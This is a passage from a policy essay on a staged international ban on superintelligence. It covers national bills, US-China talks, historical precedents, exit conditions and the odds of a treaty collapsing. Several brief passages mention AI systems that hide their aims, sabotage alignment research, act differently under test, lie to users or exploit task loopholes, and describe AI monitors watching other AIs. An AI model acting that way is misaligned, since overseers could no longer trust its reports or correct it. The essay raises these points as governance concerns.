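The two bills are some evidence that the method can get a proposal before a parliament. But ControlAI's objection to the testers also applies to its own plan. The hardest part is bringing the United States and China into one agreement, and *Designing the DIP* does not explain how national laws would lead to that. Campaigners also cannot press legislators in China as they can in London or Washington, so at some point another government would have to persuade China.

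Miotti has since said he wants an American ban to come with a policy of preventing superintelligence everywhere, starting with agreements between pairs of countries. A member of the House of Lords similarly recommended that the British government recognise the danger, prevent superintelligence at home, and then champion an international ban (Westminster Brief).

### What a country could gain by going first

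If one country passed a law first, others could copy what worked. Its officials would find out whether their definitions hold up in court and whether companies can hide forbidden research from inspectors. The British draft, for example, would let inspectors test an AI without its developer watching or keeping the results, so that the developer could not train the next model to pass. Officials would learn less in a country where few companies train large models, though Britain does have Google DeepMind.

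Going first could also make a government more believable in negotiations. If a country had already stopped its own companies, the Global Times could not so easily accuse it of seeking dominance, as the paper did after Amodei's proposal.

People who want an agreement first can answer that a country that begins alone gives up what it could have offered in exchange. If Congress has already banned something permanently, American negotiators cannot offer to stop it in return for a Chinese halt. A temporary freeze is more useful, because the United States can threaten to end it. Aguirre's plan includes such a threat. The freeze in the American bill is badly designed for this purpose, because it ends when the department is ready, whatever China has done.

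The strongest argument for the United States going first is its influence over the chip supply, which is much greater than Britain's. Sanders and Casar include export controls among the ways to stop superintelligence abroad. If the controls cut a rival's speed by half, a lone halt would gain years instead of months. The United States could restrict chips without stopping its own companies, but the controls would then look like a way to win the race. The controls would also become less effective as smugglers found new routes and Chinese manufacturers improved.

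### What it could lose

The most obvious risk is that the country falls behind. Miotti replies that ControlAI's proposed American ban would let companies go on developing other AI for defence and commerce. He also warns that superintelligence threatens every country, which is a reason not to race, but one country stopping alone may not prevent the disaster. Under the American bill, the United States would give up more of its lead than his reply suggests, because the freeze covers every new model above the threshold, including those meant for defence.

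Companies might also move. The British draft applies when a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in Britain, so it would cover a team in London that trained its models in an American data centre. If the team moved to California, the law would no longer cover it, and British inspectors would no longer know what it was doing. Leaving the United States would be much harder for a company that depends on American data centres, investors and chips.

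A badly drawn definition could do more harm in a law that other countries are supposed to copy. Under the British draft, a security company that trained an AI to break into systems on its own, to find weaknesses before criminals did, would seem to commit the main offence, because good intentions are no defence. The definition also depends on threats to British authorities. If every country wrote its own version, each would ban a somewhat different set of systems, and negotiators would still have to agree on a common definition for the treaty.

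These objections apply much less to monitoring. A country that counts its chips and registers large training runs gives up none of its lead, and few companies would move abroad to avoid the paperwork. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments begin this work without waiting for an agreement. The dispute is therefore mainly about stopping alone. The United States can more reasonably expect a large direct effect from stopping than Britain can, but it also has much more to lose.

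### Talks between the United States and China

On the day Sanders introduced his bill, he urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, as Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated over nuclear weapons. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international efforts to regulate AI, according to Scripps News.

He still agreed to talks with China that week. After a summit with Xi, the US government announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name is less significant than it sounds, because Trump had just proposed calling all AI "super intelligence". In its own statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI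 cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

These measures resemble the early stages of MIRI's six-stage plan and put no limit on training. Both governments can take part without believing that superintelligence is close or dangerous, so the talks are easier to start, but taking part reveals little about whether either government would accept a halt.

On 23 September, Amodei told the UN Security Council that a modest next step would be agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices."

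## How staging has been argued for and tried with earlier technologies

People argued about when and in what order to restrict new technologies long before anyone proposed a treaty on superintelligence. Scholars have given general reasons for acting early and for delaying irreversible steps. Governments and scientists have tried or negotiated over staged restrictions on nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and dangerous viruses.

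### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can prevent a technology's harmful effects only if they learn of them while they can still change the technology, which rarely happens. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

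*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but changing the car also means changing the many technologies that have grown up around it, a situation Collingridge called entrenchment.

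Large projects are especially hard to correct. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists the warning signs Collingridge identified: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, and the biggest AI data centres have them too. He also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design and stop looking for alternatives.

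The dilemma supports prohibiting superintelligence early, before companies have built their businesses around it, but it also implies that people know too little about a technology at that stage to justify restricting it. Supporters of a prohibition therefore have to claim that superintelligence is an exception because its main danger can be recognized before it is built.

Collingridge himself distrusted such predictions. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix easily. A temporary ban is easier to correct than building a superintelligence, because a parliament can repeal a ban. Plan A's rapid growth in chips is harder to correct than Davidson's proposal to freeze their number and add more later.

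Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He concludes that people need at least rough predictions, and that some, though not necessarily all, of the options they develop should be easy to correct. This is sensible advice for educational software, his subject, but less helpful for superintelligence, because one uncorrectable project could do so much damage that safer projects elsewhere would make no difference.

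### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made the advice to avoid irreversible steps more exact. They showed that people should be more reluctant to take such a step when they may learn something important by waiting. The OECD describes the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying the step.

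Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a piece of wild land. The owner can develop the land now or leave it wild and decide again later, when the benefits of each choice will be known. Development is permanent. The value of keeping the choice open is

average of the better choice in each possible future − the better of the two averages

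In the first term, the owner finds out which future has arrived and then chooses. In the second, the owner has to choose now, based on the average prospects. The difference between the two is never negative. Fisher stresses that it depends on the owner learning something by waiting and still being free to act on it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Scaling up is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. In their model, a regulator does not know what a company has learned and suspects that the company cares too little about harm to others. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is to cap how far the company may scale the technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in.

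This looks more like Plan A's rising ceiling than a single long halt, although the cap can stay fixed for as long as the evidence is bad. The model has a single developer that cannot evade the cap, so we can learn little from it about a race between two countries. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

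The economist Joshua Gans is more doubtful about slowing down. He argues that some harms, such as job losses, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets, so delay teaches people little about them. But the *Economic Policy* paper "Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence" notes that this argument is much weaker when nobody can reverse the rollout. Gans's view is therefore a good reason to keep releasing ordinary AI products, but not to build a superintelligence to find out what harm it does.

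### When a phase is worth its cost

Much depends on what people achieve during a phase, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a successful superintelligence has a value of 100 and a catastrophe has a value of −1,000. If people build superintelligence now, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. They could instead begin with a phase of restrictions and safety research, which itself has a value of −20.

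| Choice | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 | −10 |
| Complete a phase that works well, then build | 2% | 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 20 | 58 |
| Complete a phase that achieves little, then build | 9% | 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 1,000 − 20 | −19 |
| Never build | None | | 0 |

The phase is well worth having if it cuts the risk to 2 per cent. If it cuts the risk only to 9 per cent, it is worse than building at once, and never building is better than either. Time alone has no value here, so with these numbers the phase has to bring the risk below about 7.3 per cent to be better than never building. If people cannot tell beforehand which of the two results they will get, the phase is worth starting when the chance of cutting the risk to 2 per cent is above about 25 per cent.

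A phase can also help by revealing how large the risk is. Suppose the 10 per cent risk is the average of two equally likely cases, 1 per cent and 19 per cent, and the phase shows which is true. In the safe case people build and gain 89. In the dangerous case they refuse and gain nothing. After subtracting the loss from the phase itself, the average is 24.5. But if companies would insist on building in both cases, the average falls to −30. Research that only measures the danger is therefore useless unless somebody is willing and able to stop the building.

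The example assumes that waiting is safe, which may be wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of running an existing model each month from the danger of creating a stronger one. A pause removes only the second danger, so if safety research achieves nothing, the pause just adds months of exposure to the existing model. The paper's scenario is an 18-month progression from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. In it, a pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile after about month 16, because the existing model is dangerous by then and little development remains for the research to make safer.

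The same scenario shows how much a plan can depend on the speed of research. To keep the monthly risk under the paper's ceiling, researchers would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. Each halving takes about three months if they have all the computing power, so the work would take about 17 months. A rival is assumed to need a year to catch up, which gives the leader 30 months, including the climb itself. If research were half as productive, the safety work alone would take about 34 months, and no policy could both keep the risk under the ceiling and finish before the rival caught up. These figures are AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

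### Protective technology first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed another way to use the time, which he called differential technological development. He argued that governments and researchers should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He thought it nearly impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but people might still influence which technologies came first. In his example, quoted in *differential technological development*, defences against molecular machines should be in place before many countries can use them as weapons. Similarly, vaccines and disease sensors should come before new biological weapons.

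For AI, the protective technologies include alignment methods, secure data centres and chips that can report their activity. The MIRI team's suggestion that governments immediately fund verification research fits the principle well. It also avoids much of the argument about prohibition, since people who disagree about whether to halt AI can still agree to build the tools required for a halt.

The principle is harder to apply when the same discovery protects people and increases the danger, as with a safer design that also makes models more capable. It also leads to different priorities depending on which danger seems worst. In 2002 Bostrom himself wanted superintelligence early, because he hoped it would help people survive other technologies. He has since argued for moving quickly to AGI and pausing only once it is reached. Supporters of a prohibition now want nearly everything else to come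 before superintelligence.

### Four earlier attempts

The historical cases differ from AI in ways that affect how well staging could work.

| Technology | Who had to comply | Commercial pressure | Detecting violations | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | One country with bombs and a few that might build them | Low | Fairly easy for mines and large plants, hard for hidden bombs | Countries can dismantle bombs but not forget how to make them |
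| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small community of biologists | Low at first | Hard, but most scientists published their work | Possibly impossible if a harmful organism spread |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | A small number of virus laboratories in several countries | Low | Hard | Impossible once a pandemic has spread |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Low, but growing | Hard before a birth | Impossible for the child, though changes spread slowly |
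| Advanced AI | A few leading companies, mainly American and Chinese, with others behind | Very high | Fairly easy for large data centres, hard for new methods | Possibly impossible with superintelligence |

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The plan built on an American report that Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, helped to write. He and his co-writers doubted that inspectors alone could keep countries from secretly using their nuclear industries to make bombs. They wanted an international authority to own or manage all dangerous activities, beginning with uranium mining. If a country then seized a plant, the others would see it happen and have time to respond before the country could make bombs.

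Baruch kept the authority and added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place, and Baruch set no date for this.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and leave most of the control system for later talks. Each proposal put the early risk on the other side. Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs, and Gromyko's would have had the United States give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

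The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the talks produced no agreement. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A better order of stages might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in 1945 and the United States went on testing bombs during the negotiations.

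The United States and China are in a very similar position to the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, since they distrust each other and one is ahead. The comparison is weaker for disarmament, because no country has a superintelligence to give up. Both could therefore stop at the same moment, and the MIRI draft and Plan A apply the same limits to both from the start. China could still complain that equal limits preserve the American lead, but this is a much smaller grievance than the Soviet Union had. On the other hand, AI companies would lose a great deal of money from a halt, whereas atomic bombs were not a commercial product in 1946. Inspectors could look for large data centres much as they would have looked for uranium plants, but copies of a finished model are easier to hide than bombs.

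### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, who had already postponed an experiment that could have produced such bacteria, published a letter with ten colleagues asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or add DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

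The moratorium lasted only until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace it with precautions that increased with the risk. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed rules for the scientists it supported. It began to relax them in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

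The moratorium ended when scientists had agreed on precautions, although they still did not know how dangerous the experiments were. The later relaxation of those precautions depended more on evidence. In one study, researchers in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, and by 1982 patients were using human insulin made by modified bacteria.

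This is the most encouraging of the four cases, and its graded precautions resemble Aguirre's tiers for AI. But conditions were unusually favorable to a moratorium. The scientists mostly knew each other, depended on the same few funders and wanted to publish, so a violator would have had little to gain. Genentech, the company that first made human insulin using recombinant DNA, did not yet exist when they agreed to the moratorium. A leading AI company, by contrast, has shareholders and paying customers, and it can use a discovery without publishing it.

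The evidence was also easier to get, because researchers could test the danger they feared on mice, in a sealed room, with a virus that does not make people ill. Nobody could test a superintelligence as safely. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so their success was in preventing accidents, while a plan for AI also has to deal with deliberate misuse.

### Gain-of-function research

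Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial experiments make viruses deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, some of which soon received exemptions.

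During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits and asked a scientific advisory board for recommendations. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review procedure, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Before the department paid for an experiment that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus, its experts would now ask whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

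The pause ended once officials had a procedure, although scientists still disagreed about the danger. In 2014 two critics, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, had estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, thought the risk was many orders of magnitude lower. Nobody knew how much three years of waiting had reduced it. The American bill to ban superintelligence has a similar weakness, because its freeze ends when a department has its staff and rules.

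In the first five years of the review that replaced the pause, the department examined only a handful of projects, and critics complained that it kept its reviewers' names secret. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until officials had written a stricter policy.

This case resembles AI most closely in its risks. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread faster than people can contain it, so regulators cannot rely on learning from the first big accident. The means of control were very different, because the American government paid for most of the research it wanted to stop, whereas AI companies use private money and the government would need a law to stop them. The pause also did not bind other countries or privately funded laboratories. That mattered less than it would with AI, because no company or country expected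 to dominate the world by being first to alter a flu virus.

### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so that the child can pass the change on. It became much easier after scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The 2025 public statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same conditions.

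In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had simpler ways to prevent them from catching it from their father. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not make them public. A Chinese court later confirmed that a third child had been born and sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

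The scandal led to two more detailed proposals. In March 2019, 45 years after his letter on recombinant DNA, Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The moratorium would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, spent perhaps two years discussing the plan with other countries, and established broad agreement among its own people.

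In 2020 an international commission set up by American and British scientific academies described how heritable gene editing could proceed in stages. It said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make the intended change without causing others. The first uses should be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and to couples who had little or no other chance of a healthy child of their own. Doctors would follow the children's health, and countries would consider wider uses only after studying the first results.

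By 2020 more than 70 countries prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, and no regulator is known to have approved one since. Congress has blocked American trials since 2015 through a budget clause that it must renew every year. Commercial interest is growing, however, and in 2025 several American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique. That year three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

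The restriction has mostly lasted even though violations are hard to detect, partly because demand is low. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead. Demand for more capable AI, however, is enormous. AI is easier to monitor, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, while He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic. But one successful violation would matter far more. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the rest of the world had time to punish him and tighten the rules. If someone secretly built an uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be no time to respond.

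## What should end a phase, and what happens if it breaks

Treaties rarely include criteria for ending once they have achieved their purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with such criteria. In most, the rules on ending dealt mainly with countries that want to leave early. A phased plan for AI cannot work without criteria for ending a phase once it has achieved its purpose.

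Finke thinks an exit condition should above all track the real danger, even when companies with money at stake try to meet its wording but not its purpose. It should also let countries change their minds, be easy to verify and have worked before. These aims conflict. A ten-year limit, for example, is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. Requiring researchers to solve alignment would track the danger better, but it is hard to verify in a way that both Washington and Beijing would accept.

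### The conditions on offer

The best-known condition comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon when it came out on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The main plans offer other conditions:

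| Exit condition | Who decides | Evidence | How people could wrongly declare it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support (the statement) | Not specified | Surveys of scientists, polls or votes | Someone chooses convenient experts or questions |
| A mature science of intelligence (*A Narrow Path*) | Probably national regulators and the Safety Commission | Correct predictions of what new systems can do | The theory fits weak systems but not strong ones |
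| Alignment solved (MIRI) | The United States and China, by consensus | Years of successful research and agreement among experts | Both governments want the benefits and accept weak evidence |
| Very high certainty that expert-level AI is aligned (*Plan A*) | Regulators and the two governments | Safety cases, and research done partly by AI | The AI hides its aims or makes errors that people miss |
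| None (a permanent ban) | Nobody | None | Does not arise |

The word "consensus" doesn't specify how many researchers must agree or how low they must put the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The condition was arguably met before the statement was written if "consensus" meant that most researchers put the risk below 10 per cent, but meeting it might take decades if nearly all of them had to put the risk below 1 per cent.

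Public support is easier to measure. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. But opinion could change quickly if people saw large benefits from AI, whether or not it had become safer. The two conditions work best together because the public can refuse a risk that scientists would accept, and scientists can object to one that the public underestimates.

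Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, disliked the exit condition more than the ban. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he did not see how research could continue under a ban that lasts "until proven safe". thezvi doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and wants people to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. That seems more realistic, but someone then has to decide what level is acceptable.

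One condition in *A Narrow Path* is a good science of intelligence, which scientists could begin to test before any rule is relaxed. They could use it to predict what a new, permitted model will be able to do, and others could check the prediction once the model exists. Repeated failures would show that the science is not ready. However, a theory that correctly predicts a system's abilities may not predict what the system will try to do with them, so this condition is better for setting limits than for deciding that a superintelligence is safe.

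*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, proposes a halt lasting "years, decades, or centuries", until humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. Under the later draft agreement, either the United States or China could block a decision to end the halt. This veto would prevent one impatient government from ending the halt too early, but it would not help if both were impatient. It would also let a country that gains from the halt prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety.

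*Plan A* relies partly on the AI systems being judged. Astral Codex Ten calls this a bootstraps problem, because people want AI to help solve alignment but first need to know that it is doing honest research. In the plan, guards and other AIs watch the researchers' AI systems, and researchers build some misaligned systems to study how they behave. These precautions make sabotage harder, but they help less if an honest system makes a mistake that nobody is clever enough to find.

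A permanent ban avoids all these judgements. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the absence of superintelligence as the "only absolute guarantee" against it. But no treaty is completely permanent. Finke points out that the parties can end any treaty if they all consent, under the Vienna Convention, the main international law on treaties. In rare cases a country may also withdraw if circumstances change fundamentally, for example if a country outside the agreement came close to building more advanced AI than the members had.

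Finke recommends a compromise in which countries agree to a fixed period of restriction and set up a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits once the period ends. People would choose the conditions when they knew more, and negotiators would not have to settle the hardest question before signing. But a known end date would encourage companies to prepare for it and lobby against renewal.

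The period could also be too short. In one case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to keep later models below the chosen level of risk, but a rival would catch up after 12 months. If 12 months was the longest pause governments could agree on, it would end too soon to keep later models below that level.

### Showing that an unbuilt system is safe

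The conditions that lead to superintelligence share a deeper problem, which is that people have to show the safety of a system they are forbidden to build. Ordinary testing would not be enough even if they could build it. If a system fails with probability p each time, the probability that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row. That figure assumes the system behaves the same in tests as in use, which a deceptive system would not. If a single failure could kill everyone, people cannot run the tests at all.

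One reply is to rely on theory. Finke discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and attach a mathematical proof that the code meets a safety requirement. Such a proof is attractive between rivals because either side can check it without trusting the other. But it covers only the stated requirement, and nobody knows how to express "does not harm people" in mathematics. An expert council could also list problems that researchers must solve before the limits are relaxed, though it might leave out the most important one.

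Researchers can also study weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Some probably will, since today's models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, but success with them may be misleading. Astral Codex Ten expects AI to become harder to align on the way to superintelligence, because it will act more independently, plan deceptions more coherently and have options it never encountered in training. Scher and colleagues likewise expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They note that developers have not yet solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its rules.

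Stepwise testing is meant to narrow this gap. Finke envisages raising the compute limit in gradual steps, and *Plan A* raises its ceiling in a similar way. If each new system is only slightly stronger than one that people understand well, any unpleasant surprise should be small enough to correct. But ten steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. The earlier steps may also be poor preparation for the step from a system that people can contain to one that they cannot.

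The three replies are more convincing together. Regulators could require scientists to predict a new model's abilities and behaviour before each increase, and refuse the next increase if the predictions were wrong. That would be a reasonable test of progress up to expert level. Beyond that level, any exit condition means relying on theory that could be wrong, and the plans differ mainly in how good the theory must be before anyone relies on it.

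### How long agreements last

An agreement may also fail before anyone meets its exit condition. If it fails with probability h each year, the probability that it survives T years is

(1 − h)^T

| Probability of failure each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

For an agreement to have an even chance of lasting the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, its risk of breaking down must stay below about 3.4 per cent a year. For 50 years, the risk must stay below about 1.4 per cent a year.

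Past treaties give only a rough idea of what is realistic. START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 1994 to 2009, and New START did so from 2011 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. That is one breakdown in about 27 years of operation, or a little under 4 per cent a year. The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States left in May 2018. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Together, these agreements broke down three times in about 59 years of operation, or about 5 per cent a year.

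Three treaties are far too few to estimate a rate from, and choosing different ones would change the result. For example, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It is also unclear which treaties an AI agreement would resemble. Arms control between two rivals seems closest, but those rivals were not giving up a large source of economic growth.

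The United States left the Iran deal after a change of president, even though inspectors kept reporting that Iran was respecting the main limits. Friedman makes the general point that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders, technology and relative power change. A treaty can also lapse at its end date, as New START did on 5 February 2026 after President Trump declined to take up a Russian proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). This left the United States and Russia without agreed limits on the weapons it covered for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, 2026).

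*Plan A* is somewhat more pessimistic about an AI deal than these treaties would suggest. Friedman reports its estimate as a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year. But Lifland's estimate for the first five years is 35 to 40 per cent, or 8 to 10 per cent a year. Both can be right only if the yearly risk falls to about 3 or 4 per cent in the second five years.

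The risk that an agreement breaks down could plausibly fall over time, since badly designed agreements tend to fail early and the others have time to build working institutions. The risk could also rise. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models two countries that pause AI development but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch the leader. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips.

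The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement would be worth keeping for 31.8 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the agreement would not be worth starting. Joint safety research that both sides could verify would extend the 18.9 months to 25.5. These numbers depend on assumed benefits and costs and are not a forecast, but the mechanism is a good reason to limit chips during a halt. *Plan A*, by contrast, would stop at expert level for about five years while chip production continued.

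Elections and renewal dates also concentrate the risk in particular years. A constant h is still useful for comparing a ten-year plan with a fifty-year one, but negotiators should care more about what would raise or lower h.

### What a collapse leaves behind

When a halt collapses, AI development does not simply restart from where it stopped. Companies can immediately use whatever chips and methods have accumulated in the meantime. The resulting jump is roughly

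growth in available chips × improvement in methods

For comparison, suppose that ordinary progress multiplies chips by four a year, as in Gan's model, and the efficiency of methods by three, the figure that MIRI uses. A normal year then brings a twelvefold gain. After a ten-year halt, the jump would be:

| During the halt | Size of the jump | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips frozen, methods improve 1.2 times a year | 6 | 0.7 |
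| Chips frozen, methods improve 1.5 times a year | 58 | 1.6 |
| Chips and methods each improve 1.5 times a year | 3,300 | 3.3 |
| Chips double and methods improve 1.5 times a year | 59,000 | 4.4 |

In the last case, more than four years of progress could happen in the first few months after the collapse. The halt would still have delayed that level of AI by more than five years. But researchers would lose the chance to study the systems in between, which is the part of ordinary development that matters most for learning from mistakes. These figures probably overstate the speed of the jump, because a developer might take a while to make full use of so many chips, especially if experienced staff had left the field.

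The race could also be closer than before, because a long halt gives the country behind time to build chips and train researchers. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Both governments would then have less time to be careful.

Some benefits of an agreement would survive its collapse. Researchers would keep what they had learned about alignment, and governments would know much more about where the chips were. A good agreement would also include rules for its own failure, such as a slow return to large training runs. A government that had just quit might ignore those rules, but its companies and allies could still demand that it follow them.

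The notice period for withdrawal is hard to set. A longer one gives the remaining countries more protection from a member that leaves, but less from a country that never joined, because members must wait longer before they are free to respond. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest large data centre project so far took, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly started building one.

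### When a temporary rule becomes permanent

A restriction can also outlast its purpose. Some people will benefit from keeping it, including inspectors with careers in enforcement and companies whose older products would face new competition. Finke warns that such people may work to preserve an agreement even after safe development becomes possible. A demanding exit condition helps them because they can always ask for more proof. One reader of thezvi's newsletter doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions in the superintelligence statement.

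Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard, since supporters then have to make a successful case for renewal. The MIRI draft has a review every three years and a right to withdraw, and British ministers would have to justify to Parliament each renewal of an emergency order. But renewal can become routine. The American restriction on trials of heritable genome editing is a clause in the annual budget that has been renewed each year for a decade.

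The more frightening possibility is that the body enforcing the halt becomes too powerful. Ball believes a real ban would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, and thinks this would be worse than no ban. thezvi replies that there are other choices, and others in the same debate note that governments already ban unsafe products without a world authority. But each country enforces its own bans on those products, and some violations are tolerable. Hardly any would be tolerable under a ban on superintelligence, so Ball's worry is more serious than the comparison suggests.

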